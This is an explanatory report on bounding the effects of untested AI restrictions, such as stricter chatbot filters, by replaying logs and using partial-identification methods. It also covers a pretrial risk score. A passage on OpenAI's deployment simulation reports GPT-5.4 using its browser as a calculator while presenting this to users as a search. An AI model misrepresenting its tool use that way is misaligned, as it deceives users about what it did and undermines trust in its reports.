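# Predicting the effects of untested restrictions on AI deployment from observational data

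## Why data from current deployments cannot by themselves predict a new restriction

Governments and companies restrict what AI systems may do, who may use them and where they may run. For example, a developer may tighten the filter on a chatbot or take a tool away from an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by running other software), and a ministry may ban a product from schools. Anyone considering a restriction wants to know in advance how much harm it would prevent and what drawbacks it would have. Often nobody has ever applied the restriction, and the available evidence is observational. It consists of session logs, incident reports and other records of ordinary use under the policy in force at the time (the status quo), with no experiment under way.

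Records of current deployments show what happened without the restriction, but its effect is the difference between that and what would have happened with it. Even millions of records may therefore leave the effect almost entirely unknown. Economists have worried about this problem since at least the 1950s, and from the late 1980s they and statisticians worked out how much uncertainty it leaves. They usually express the answer as a range from the lowest to the highest effect that fits the data. Assumptions narrow the range, sometimes to a single number, but they have to come from outside the records.

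### Potential outcomes

A potential outcome is the outcome a case would have under a given policy, whether or not anyone applied that policy to it. A chatbot session's outcome can be coded as 1 if it ends in harm and 0 if it does not. The session has two potential outcomes, Y(0) under the status quo and Y(1) under the restriction, and the restriction's effect on it is Y(1) − Y(0). The effect is −1 if the restriction prevents a harm, +1 if it causes one, and 0 if the session ends the same way under both policies. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same session, because it takes place only once, under one policy. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, holds that potential outcomes are the best way to understand causal inference in general, and that they are most useful in observational studies and in experiments that did not go to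 plan.

Policy questions mostly concern the average of these individual effects, which is the harm rate if every session ran under the restriction minus the harm rate if every session ran without it. Because users talk to one another and try again elsewhere, a rule that covers everybody may work differently from the same rule applied to a handful of accounts. Charles Manski's *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the general point that social interactions can make a full-scale programme turn out differently from a small experiment. Y(1) therefore stands for the outcome with the restriction in force for every session.

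An effect is point-identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix a single value for it. It is partially identified if they would only narrow it to a range, whose ends are called bounds. The bounds are sharp if the same data and assumptions justify no narrower range.

### The no-assumption bounds

Suppose harm occurs in 2 of every 1,000 sessions with a chatbot, and the developer is considering a new restriction. None of the sessions had the restriction. What would the harm rate be with it?

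It helps to start from the more general case in which some sessions did run under the restriction. Let p be their share of all sessions, and m the harm rate among them. Let u be the harm rate that the remaining sessions would have had, had the restriction covered them too. The harm rate under a universal restriction is then

p × m + (1 − p) × u.

The records give p, the share of sessions that ran with the restriction, and m, the harm rate in those sessions. They cannot give u, the harm rate the other sessions would have had under the restriction, because those sessions ran without it. An analyst can assume, for instance, that the two groups of sessions are alike, so that u equals m. The alternative is to use the lowest and highest possible values of u, which are 0 and 1 for an outcome between 0 and 1. The harm rate across all sessions under the restriction must then lie between p × m and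 p × m + (1 − p). These limits are called the no-assumption bounds. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, traces this method to a 1990 paper by Manski.

If nobody has applied the restriction, p is zero, the term containing m disappears, and the bounds become 0 and 1. The records therefore contribute nothing to the estimate of harm under the restriction. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) uses the same formula in probability notation, and its bounds are also 0 and 1 when there are no cases under the new policy.

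Data from current deployments do establish the harm rate without the restriction, 0.002, because every session ran under the status quo. The harm rate under the restriction could be anything from 0 to 1, so the change in the harm rate lies between −0.002 and +0.998. Maringgele (2025) released the software package CausalBoundingEngine in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, a bachelor's thesis that compares methods for computing bounds. The package's code for Manski's formula gives the same bounds for a harm rate of 0.002 and a policy that nobody has applied.

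The two ends are very unequal because the outcome is rare. A restriction cannot remove more harm than there is, so the best possible result here is a fall of 2 per 1,000 sessions, but the data do not rule out harm in every session. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 700 of the same 1,000 sessions give the user something useful. The bounds on the change in usefulness are then −0.7 and +0.3, which are much closer to balanced, although the range is equally wide. Serious harms from AI systems tend to be rare per session, and for rare harms the no-assumption bounds always allow at most a small, known reduction in harm without ruling out a very large increase.

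An analyst can reasonably rule out that a stricter filter would harm 998 of every 1,000 sessions, but only by using knowledge of how filters work and how people use chatbots, which the logs don't contain. Ruling it out therefore adds an assumption, and the no-assumption bounds show how much the answer depends on it. Those bounds still rely on knowing that the outcome has a minimum and a maximum. If the outcome were money lost per session, with no limit on the loss, there would be no upper bound.

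### What it would help to have tried the restriction somewhere

Without further assumptions, the range does not shrink just because the restriction has been used in some sessions. Suppose the developer had already applied it to half of the sessions, which staff chose for reasons they did not record, and that harm occurred in 1 of 1,000 restricted sessions and 3 of 1,000 of the others. The formula above puts the harm rate under a universal restriction between 0.0005 and 0.5005. The harm rate with no restriction anywhere is now uncertain too, because the restricted sessions do not show how often harm would have occurred without the restriction. That rate lies between 0.0015 and 0.5015. The change therefore lies between −0.501 and +0.499, a range that has shifted but is still 1 wide.

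If staff had tossed a coin to decide whether to restrict each session, and if each session's outcome depended only on the rule it ran under, the restricted and unrestricted groups would differ only by chance, and the effect would be point-identified at −0.002. The same assumption does not help when no session has been restricted, because there is no second group to compare. Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which holds when the old policy sometimes took, in similar cases, every action that the new policy would take. Most standard methods for learning from observational data need overlap, including matching restricted cases with similar unrestricted ones. A restriction that nobody has ever applied violates overlap in every case it would affect, and adjusting for more user characteristics cannot fix that.

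Overlap can also hold for part of a population. Manski considers an ideal experiment on a group that makes up a known fraction of everyone the policy would cover. The experiment establishes the outcome for that group but not for the rest, so it can only bound the outcome for the whole population. Suppose a flawless pilot covers a tenth of users and finds a harm rate of 0.001 among them. Without any assumption about the other users, the harm rate under a universal restriction could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.9001, a range only a tenth narrower than it would be without the pilot. In practice, analysts get more from pilots only by assuming that the other users would respond in roughly the same way.

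### Four response types

The same bounds can be derived by classifying sessions by response type, which makes it easier to add assumptions. With two policies and a binary outcome, each session belongs to one of four types: it ends in harm under both policies, under neither, only without the restriction, or only with it. Many factors may determine a session's type, such as the user's mood, the wording of a question and the time of day. None of them needs to be modelled, because they affect the outcome only by determining which of the four types the session belongs to.

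The records limit the shares of the four types but do not determine them. A session that ended in harm under the status quo is either "both" or "only without", so those two shares add up to 0.002. Every other session is either "neither" or "only with", and those shares add up to 0.998. The average effect is the share of "only with" minus the share of "only without". The table shows the two extreme ways to divide the illustration's sessions among the types.

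| Response type | Harm under the status quo | Harm under the restriction | Share in the most favourable case | Share in the least favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | 0 | 0.002 |
| Neither | no | no | 0.998 | 0 |
| Only without the restriction | yes | no | 0.002 | 0 |
| Only with the restriction | no | yes | 0 | 0.998 |
| Change in the harm rate | | | −0.002 | +0.998 |

Both columns reproduce the logs perfectly, and so does every mixture of the two. Every value between the bounds is therefore consistent with the logs, so the bounds are sharp, meaning they cannot be narrowed without more data or assumptions.

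Finding the extreme columns is a small linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum whose unknowns obey linear equations and inequalities. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, first presented at a conference in 1994, turned this into a general procedure. The unknowns are the shares of the types, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each rate in the data is a sum of certain shares, which gives an equation. The effect of interest is another sum of shares, with plus and minus signs, and a solver computes its minimum and maximum. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, writes out the program for one policy variable and one outcome, then works out in which more complicated settings a single program of this kind still gives the sharp bounds. His results assume that every combination of values has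 a positive probability of appearing in the data. An untested restriction violates that assumption by definition. A problem with four types can still be solved by hand as above, but the violation is a reason to be careful with general-purpose software.

An invented court case from Balke and Pearl shows what the procedure can do with richer data. A firm that markets an antacid mails free samples to a random 10% of households in a city, and researchers record who received a sample, who took the drug and who developed an ulcer. Ulcers occur in 50% of people who took the drug and 26% of those who did not. But people with stomach pain may be more likely both to take an antacid and to get an ulcer, so this comparison is weak evidence about the drug's effect. Balke and Pearl define 16 types of people by combining four ways of reacting to the sample with four ways of reacting to the drug. They assume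 only that the mailing was random and that a sample affects ulcers solely by getting people to take the drug. The program calculates that the drug's average effect is between −0.23 and −0.15, which means that the drug lowers the ulcer rate by at least 15 percentage points, even though ulcers are about twice as common among its users.

So bounds can be narrow even without strong assumptions. This narrow range depends on two features of the data: there are people on both sides of the comparison, and something random made people on one side more likely to move to the other. Without the first feature, the narrowing disappears entirely. For the chatbot figures, where no one took the treatment, Balke and Pearl's formulas again give bounds of −0.002 and +0.998.

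Response types also distinguish an intervention that affects no one from one that helps some people and harms others, even when the average effect is close to zero in both cases. Maringgele imagines an educational programme with an average effect close to zero, in which between 12% and 23% of students benefit while others do worse. A restriction could similarly prevent some harms and cause about as many others, and a regulator who looked only at the harm rate would see little or no change.

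### Adding monotone response

Monotone response is the assumption that a change moves outcomes in only one direction. Here it means that the restriction never increases harm, so any session that would end well without it would also end well with it. Of the four types, "only with the restriction" therefore has a share of zero. Balke and Pearl add this kind of constraint to an example about whether two friends, Ann and Bob, go to a party. One of Bob's response types is to go only when Ann stays away. Someone who thinks Bob is never spiteful sets the share of that type to zero and solves the program again.

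In the chatbot illustration, all 998 sessions per 1,000 that ended without harm must now be of the type "neither". Each of the 2 harmful sessions could be either "both" or "only without", so the change in the harm rate lies between −0.002 and 0. The width of the range has shrunk from 1 to 0.002.

The lower bound still comes from the records, while the upper bound of 0 comes directly from the assumption. No record from the status quo could have contradicted that assumption, because a type that can be identified only under the restriction looks exactly like "neither" without it. Such assumptions often tighten only one bound. In one of Bellot's worked examples, with three variables, the sum of two probabilities lies between 0.80 and 1.60, and assuming monotone response raises the lower bound to 1.15 but leaves the upper bound unchanged.

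The assumption also does not show that the restriction does any good. The range still includes zero, so a rule that prevents nothing fits the data as well as one that prevents everything. If the developer also assumes that the restriction never makes a session more useful, the change in usefulness in the earlier illustration lies between −0.7 and 0. Together, the two assumptions settle the direction of any effect but bring the developer no closer to a decision, because the restriction may have no benefit and may not reduce usefulness either.

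The assumption of monotone response can also be false, because a restriction can increase harm. A refusal may keep a worried user from hearing a warning that the chatbot would have given. The most general reason the assumption fails is displacement, where the blocked activity moves to another product, site or account and the outcome may be worse. Whether the assumption is safe therefore depends on the restriction and on how one measures harm. If one measures only harm in this developer's own sessions, the assumption is easier to defend because displaced harm does not count, but the answer is less useful to a regulator.

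A cautious analyst may prefer to relax the assumption by a stated amount. Suppose the restriction causes harm in at most 1 of 1,000 sessions that would otherwise have ended well. The upper bound then rises from 0 to roughly +0.001. If the limit is 1 in 100, the bound rises to about +0.01, which is five times the largest benefit the restriction could have. When the outcome is rare, very few exceptions can outweigh the possible benefit. Lafférs (2015), in *Bounding Average Treatment Effects using Linear Programming*, similarly concluded that small departures from the usual assumptions could substantially widen the bounds on the effect of parents' schooling on their children's schooling.

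### Why more records do not help

Sampling error is easy to confuse with an identification problem. Sampling error arises because a finite set of records is only a sample of what the system does, and it shrinks as records accumulate. Manski defines an identification problem as one in which the assumptions, combined with unlimited observations from a given source, are still not enough to determine the quantity of interest. Balke and Pearl separate the two by treating the observed rates as known exactly and asking what would follow.

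If the developer's figure of 2 in 1,000 came from exactly 1,000 sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the true harm rate would run from about 0.0002 to 0.007. With 2,000 harms in a million sessions, it would run from about 0.0019 to 0.0021. The developer would then know the restriction's largest possible benefit more precisely, but the bounds on its effect would still be 1 apart, even after a billion sessions.

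*Partial Identification*, an interactive teaching page, describes the belief that more data narrows the bounds as the main misconception about these methods, and it plots the width of Manski's bounds as a flat line at 1.0 from 100 records to 5,000. Bellot and Dhir found some narrowing when they simulated simple systems with two yes-or-no variables and used two methods to estimate ranges for a variety of causal quantities. The average width for the older method fell from 0.92 with 10 records to 0.71 with 100 and 0.63 with 400. Their own method started at 0.70 and also reached 0.63. The early narrowing comes from a reduction in sampling error. In their theory, the ranges converge to the true bounds as the number of records grows without limit, and the only uncertainty left is about what the data cannot identify.

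AI developers with large deployments collect enormous logs, and statistics computed from those logs have tiny error bars. A forecast of a new restriction's effects may also have a tiny error bar if it comes from a model trained on the logs. That error bar measures how precisely the model fits current conditions, not whether the model's assumptions would hold under a policy that nobody has tried.

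### How economists came to the problem

Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that a record of past regularities may be all a forecaster needs while a policy stays the same, but that predicting the effects of a new policy requires some knowledge of the relations that produced those regularities. In 1976, Robert Lucas criticised the way governments used the large economic models of his day to simulate new policies. The models summarised how households and firms had behaved under past policies, but people adjust to a new policy, so the relations in the model shift just when the government relies on them. Chatbot users may also adjust to a new restriction. How often they rephrase a question after a refusal, in logs from a permissive system, may be a poor guide to how often they would do so once refusals were common.

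Lucas's objection does not apply to the no-assumption bounds, because they allow for any change in behaviour, which is also why they are so wide. If we narrow them by assuming that a regularity seen under the old policy will hold under the new one, the objection applies again.

James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil later described this problem as one of three tasks for economics in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation* (2005). The tasks are evaluating policies that governments have carried out, forecasting what those policies would do in new surroundings, and predicting the effects of policies never tried. *Marginal treatment effects* (2017), a textbook chapter that follows their scheme, matches the first task with internal validity (whether a study is right about the people in it) and the second with external validity (whether its findings carry over to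 other people and places). Neither kind of validity covers the third task, because there are no studies of policies never tried.

The epidemiologist James Robins derived bounds on treatment effects in 1989 in work on AIDS treatment trials, and Manski did so in 1990 in economics. Balke and Pearl credit both and show that these bounds are wider than necessary for trials in which some patients do not follow their assigned treatment.

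Economists still disagree over how to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, a set of lecture slides, recommends structural models, which describe how people make decisions and then add elements that have not occurred before. In his view, methods that only compare treated with untreated groups cannot solve the problem unless somebody runs a demonstration programme, which amounts to trying the policy. Manski shares the goal of predicting policy effects, but objects that structural models usually produce a single number, often by relying on assumptions he considers too strong to believe. He is at least as critical of researchers who avoid the difficulty by answering a different question, for instance by estimating a policy's effect on whichever group happens to allow a clean estimate. A developer could make the same mistake by measuring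 the effect of last year's milder filter very precisely and offering that as the forecast for this year's strict one.

Manski's own position rests on the idea that a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger, which he named the Law of Decreasing Credibility in a 2003 book. This is close to a truism when one set of assumptions contains another, because anything that makes the smaller set false also makes the larger set false. But the law does not rank assumptions of different kinds, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether "this restriction never increases harm" is easier to believe than "this restriction would work here as it did in a neighbouring country".

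Within its range, though, the law is a practical guide. In the chatbot illustration, the upper bound of 0 came from assuming that the restriction causes no harm in any session. The developer could have assumed only that the restriction causes no more harms than it prevents. This weaker assumption allows the restriction to cause harm in some sessions, but it gives the same bounds, −0.002 and 0, so the developer has no reason to defend the stronger one.

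These methods are still rarely used. Maringgele attributes this to a scattered literature, little guidance on which method suits which problem and, until recently, a lack of usable software. Another obstacle may be that a range of possible effects is not enough to determine which policy to choose. When the range includes both benefit and harm, as −0.002 to +0.998 does, policymakers also need a decision rule. Manski favours choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the welfare lost compared with the best choice someone who knew the truth could make.

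## Adding a stricter filter to a chatbot

Many chatbots have a filter, usually a smaller AI model that reads each request, and often the answer too, and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous. Suppose a developer has built a stricter filter than the current one but has never deployed it. The no-assumption bounds on its effect are as wide as for any other untested restriction. But the filter takes text as input, so the developer can run it on past conversations and see which ones it would have blocked.

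### Replay and shadow running

Replay means running a proposed rule over stored records to see which cases it would have changed. The developer might run the new filter on the text of last month's sessions and count those that score above the blocking threshold. In shadow running, the filter scores live requests as they arrive and the scores are logged, but users get the usual answers. Replay is quicker and lets the developer try many thresholds on the same month of data. Shadow running takes longer, but it uses current sessions and shows whether the filter can keep up with real traffic. With either method, the new filter doesn't block anything, so users behave as they do under the status quo.

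Counting the blocks takes some care because a session usually contains several requests. If the filter had blocked the third request, the user might never have typed the fourth. The first flag in a session is therefore a sound prediction of a block, but later flags come from a conversation that the filter would have changed. Having several requests in a session also means that a developer's published rate per request doesn't determine the share of sessions with at least one flag. For example, if a filter flags 0.05% of requests and every session has ten requests, that share could be anywhere from 0.05%, if the flags are concentrated in as few sessions as possible, to 0.5%, if no session has more than one.

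### How the blocked share limits the effect

Assume for now that the filter has no effect on sessions it does not flag. Those sessions would end the same way with the filter as without it, and the records already show how they ended. Only the flagged sessions are uncertain. Let b be their share of all sessions, h the harm rate among them under the status quo, and v the harm rate they would have with the filter on. The change in the overall harm rate is

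b × (v − h).

We can get b from replay and h by having someone read and label the flagged sessions. The records contain no information about v, so we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. The change therefore lies between −b × h and b × (1 − h), a range of width b. For an outcome on another scale, the width is b times the difference between the highest and lowest possible outcomes.

This is Manski's formula for a restriction that has already covered part of the population. If the filter does nothing to unflagged sessions, they count as sessions that have already run under it, so the share p in the formula rises from 0 to 1 − b even though nobody has switched the filter on. Overlap fails only in the flagged sessions.

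Suppose a month of records contains 1,000,000 sessions, of which 2,000 ended in harm. Replay flags 4,000 sessions, of which 600 were harmful. At best, the filter prevents all 600 harms. At worst, it prevents none of them and causes harm in the other 3,400 flagged sessions. The change in the number of harmful sessions therefore lies between −600 and +3,400. Without the replay and the assumption about unflagged sessions, the range would have been −2,000 to +998,000.

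The upper bound is still very unlikely, since it requires every wrongly blocked user to come to harm because of the block. Under monotone response, the range becomes −600 to 0. The replay also shows that 1,400 harmful sessions would pass the filter. If unflagged sessions stay the same, the filter can prevent at most 30% of the harm, whatever we assume about the blocked users.

The same calculation works for usefulness. If 2,500 of the 4,000 flagged sessions had been useful to the user, the change in the number of useful sessions would lie between −2,500 and +1,500. Blocking a session is unlikely to make it more useful, so most of the plausible values are negative.

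The result also covers replacing one filter with another. The width is then the share of sessions that the two filters would treat differently, because the change doesn't affect sessions that both would block or both would allow. When the new filter is looser, the missing outcomes are those of requests that the old filter blocked and the new one allows.

### Direct effects and behavioural responses

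The direct effect of a filter is what would change if it blocked answers to flagged requests and users otherwise behaved as before. The behavioural response is everything users do differently because of the filter. Some rephrase the request or try another service, while others leave or stop asking about certain subjects.

Replay measures the direct effect, which in the illustration is 600 harmful sessions stopped and 3,400 harmless ones wrongly blocked. It cannot measure the behavioural response, because nobody in the records had encountered the new filter.

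The simplest way to add a behavioural response is to suppose that a share r of the users behind the 600 harmful sessions reach the same result by another route. If the wrongly blocked sessions remain harmless, the change in harm is

−600 × (1 − r).

If r is 0.25, the filter prevents 450 harms. If r is 0.9, it prevents 60. An analyst who could show that r is at most 0.3 could bound the change in harms between −600 and −420, establishing that the filter prevents some harms. Without a limit on r, the range is again −600 to 0.

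A developer may not need an exact value of r. Suppose it considers one prevented harm worth ten wrongly blocked sessions. The filter is then worth having if 600 × (1 − r) × 10 exceeds 3,400, so r must be below about 0.43. Evidence that r is between 0 and 0.3 would be enough for a decision, even though the filter could prevent harm in anywhere from 420 to 600 sessions.

The formula for r only accounts for user reactions that weaken the filter's effect, but reactions could also strengthen it. Some users may give up after the filter stops them once, which could prevent some of the 1,400 harmful sessions that it misses. The reduction in harm could then exceed 600. The lower bound of −600 also depends on unflagged sessions staying the same, and there are 996,000 of them, so even small changes matter. If as few as 1 in 1,000 could change in either direction, the bounds become −1,596 and +4,396.

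Usefulness depends even more on what users do after being blocked. Suppose the 4,000 flagged sessions belong to 4,000 different people, and 5% of them leave after being blocked. If each person who leaves would otherwise have had 50 more sessions, the developer loses 10,000 sessions, more than twice as many as the filter blocks. Some evidence suggests that blocks drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's Claude models, partly because of its safeguards. His account shows the direction of the response among one group of customers, but it doesn't include a rate that could replace the 5%.

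The filter's effect also depends on what the user receives instead of the blocked answer. When a filter stops a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable Claude model answers it (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A developer with such a system can extend the replay by having the weaker model answer the stored requests and then grading the answers. If 50 of the 600 harmful requests still got a harmful answer, the direct effect would be −550. The extended replay would also show how much worse the 3,400 harmless users were served, but not which of them came back the next day.

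### Errors in the harm labels

The illustration so far depends on knowing the number of harmful sessions. In practice, a person or another AI model has to read each session and decide whether it was harmful, and either can be wrong. The transcript also shows only what the chatbot wrote, so a label such as "harmful" usually means that the answer contained something dangerous, and is weak evidence of what the user did with it.

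Suppose that up to 200 of the 4,000 flagged sessions are mislabelled. The true number of harmful sessions among them then lies between 400 and 800. If it is 800, the filter could prevent 800 harms. If it is 400, the other 3,600 sessions are harmless and could in principle turn out badly. The bounds widen from −600 and +3,400 to −800 and +3,600, so each possible labelling error adds two sessions to the width. Under monotone response, the range is −800 to 0.

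Errors can be much larger than this. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of methods for altering a language model's behaviour, checked a simple labeller against an independent judge. The labeller detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Of 160 answers, the judge classified 80 as refusals. The labeller found 46 of these and missed 34, mostly answers that declined without using a stock phrase. It wrongly labelled only 1 of the other 80 answers as a refusal.

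The study was about refusals, but the arithmetic would be the same for harm. If a harm labeller made errors at those rates, a count of 600 among 4,000 flagged sessions would imply that about 980 were really harmful, and the bounds would move to about −980 and +3,020. Correcting for known error rates shifts the bounds without widening them. Uncertainty about the error rates widens the bounds, and the rates can change with the material. In the same study, the labeller and the judge agreed 78% of the time overall, but 50% of the time where the researchers had altered the model most strongly and its output had become incoherent.

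Labels on the unflagged sessions don't affect the bounds, because those sessions contribute nothing to the change. They do affect any claim about the share of harm the filter stops. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions as harmful. About 1,000 of the 1,400 harms that the filter seemed to miss would then be labelling errors. The filter would catch about 60% of the real harm instead of 30%, but the number of harms it could prevent would be the same.

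### Published figures on blocked traffic

Anthropic has published figures on how much traffic several filters refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. An improved version with the same coverage refused about 1.74%.

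The team then trained a filter for chemical weapons alone and tested it by replaying 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the site's free and paying users. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so sampling error alone could put the true increase anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used shadow running to test a later system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper also gives refusal rates on production traffic for three other designs. The table converts all these figures into the width of the bounds, on the assumption that unblocked cases are unaffected.

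| Filter | Share of traffic refused or flagged | Width of the bounds per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, first version | about 44% | 440,000 |
| Sharma and colleagues, improved version | about 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Sharma and colleagues, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than before | 3,800 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, older design with separate input and output filters | 0.073% | 730 |
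| Cunningham and colleagues, single filter reading request and answer together | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, two filters in sequence | 0.036% | 360 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | 0.05% | 500 |

A "case" in the table is a conversation in some rows and a single query in others, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the 0.38% was an increase, measured per conversation, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons.

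A filter can have narrow bounds without being useful. For example, a filter that blocks nothing has bounds of zero width and no benefit. Calculating where the bounds lie, and not just how far apart they are, requires h, the proportion of blocked cases that were harmful, which the traffic figures do not include. Sharma and colleagues treat refusals on ordinary traffic as false positives, which assumes that h is close to zero there. Without this assumption, we know only that the final system in the table would change the number of harmful queries by between −500 and +500 per million.

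An average over all traffic can also hide heavy blocking in one subject. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Its later post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the weaker model answered the question "What is protein?" *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards interfered.

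The blocked-share result applies to each group of users separately. For Fable 5, the blocked share b was below 0.05 across all sessions. For someone who asked only about biology, b was close to 1, and replay would barely have narrowed the bounds on the filter's effect for that user. A regulator who cares about medical researchers would therefore learn little from the overall figure.

### Whether live data confirmed the forecasts

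Some developers' forecasts are too vague to check. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for programmers, says the company expected its cybersecurity measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which almost any result would fit. Anthropic gave a more specific forecast for its revised biology filter, reporting in August 2026 that the new version had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. On 1 September, Axios reported that users could expect the same 85% reduction, and some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither source gives a rate measured in live use after the change.

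The Anthropic papers offer a partial check on the blocked share. For two of their designs, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models. The refusal rates on Anthropic's own traffic were 0.073% and 0.038%, so replaying the public conversations overestimated the rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. The paper describes the final system's 0.05% as both the result of shadow running and the refusal rate in the first week after deployment, so readers can't tell whether the share changed once the filter began to block people.

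At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran a much fuller test of a related problem, predicting how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The team cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the upcoming model write the reply. A grading model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using tools. After each release, the team repeated the grading on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

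The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. It later improved the simulation and revised the forecasts, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. Forecasts for two earlier models were retrospective. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, was right in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

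The result was weaker when replay was compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. Replay's prediction was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Replay helped mainly where the rate had changed substantially. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

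The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own live conversations in the simulation. The behavior was still much rarer than in live use, which suggested that differences between the simulation and the product had caused the error. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

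This is fairly encouraging for filters. A filter scores stored text without generating a new reply, so a developer who runs the same version in replay and in the product should get nearly the same scores. The more relevant error here comes from changes in what people write. The factor of 2.5 doesn't show how users would respond to a stricter filter, because people who moved from one version of ChatGPT to the next were not reacting to a new block. Williams and colleagues also simulated only a single reply, so their method doesn't cover what the user would have written next.

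The forecast can match the live rate even if the labels are wrong, because the same graders produced both figures. If they missed half of all cases in both the simulation and the product, the forecast would look accurate, but both rates would be half their true values.

Very rare harms are also hard to measure. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a million messages would contain about five cases, and the 95% confidence interval for a count of five is roughly 2 to 12. The archive may contain that few truly dangerous requests for a weapons filter to block. Replay could then estimate the number of wrongly blocked requests precisely, but give only a very rough estimate of the filter's largest possible benefit.

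Outsiders also have no access to the conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A regulator could use public conversations to roughly estimate how much a proposed filter would block, but would need the developer's traffic for a closer estimate. To estimate r, either the regulator or the developer would need records of what people did after a block.

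## Changing a pretrial risk score that was always applied the same way

A pretrial risk score is much simpler than a chatbot filter. It adds up points for a few facts about someone who has just been arrested, and a judge can use the result when deciding whether to release them before trial. Replay is exact because anyone with the case files can recalculate the score under new rules and list the people whose result would change. As with a filter, the no-assumption bounds are as wide as those people's share of all cases. Narrowing the bounds requires an assumption about how those people would have fared. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tried assuming that people with similar records respond in similar ways.

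### The Public Safety Assessment

Dane County, Wisconsin, uses a pretrial risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the county could change the assessment's rules without risking worse results. The assessment uses eight risk factors, mostly about the current charge and criminal history. Age is the only demographic factor. The assessment gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the person will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

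Fixed weights produce the flag. An earlier draft of the study, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), lists them.

| Risk factor | Points towards the flag |
|---|---|
| Current violent offence, aged 21 or over | 2 |
| Current violent offence, aged 20 or under | 3 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One or two earlier violent convictions | 1 |
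| Three or more earlier violent convictions | 2 |

The flag appears when the sum reaches 4. A 30-year-old arrested for a violent offence with another charge pending has 3 points and no flag. An old shoplifting conviction would add a fourth point and trigger the flag.

A second set of rules turns the three results into a recommendation to the judge. If there is a flag, the recommendation is always cash bail and the closest supervision. If there is no flag, then except for some serious charges and extraditions, the recommendation is release on a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) when both scores are below 5, and cash bail otherwise. The judge can ignore the recommendation. Lowering the threshold for the flag would make the system more restrictive.

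Dane County also ran an experiment that randomized whether one judge received the assessment at each first hearing. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the assessment in 948 of them. According to the 2021 draft, the arrested person went on to commit a new violent crime in 109 cases, or just under 6%.

This trial randomised whether the judge saw the score, but the score itself was always calculated the same way. For a person with 5 points, the judge saw either an assessment with a flag or no assessment at all, never an assessment without a flag. Overlap therefore fails for every person whose flag a new rule would change, because the probability of their getting a different result was zero.

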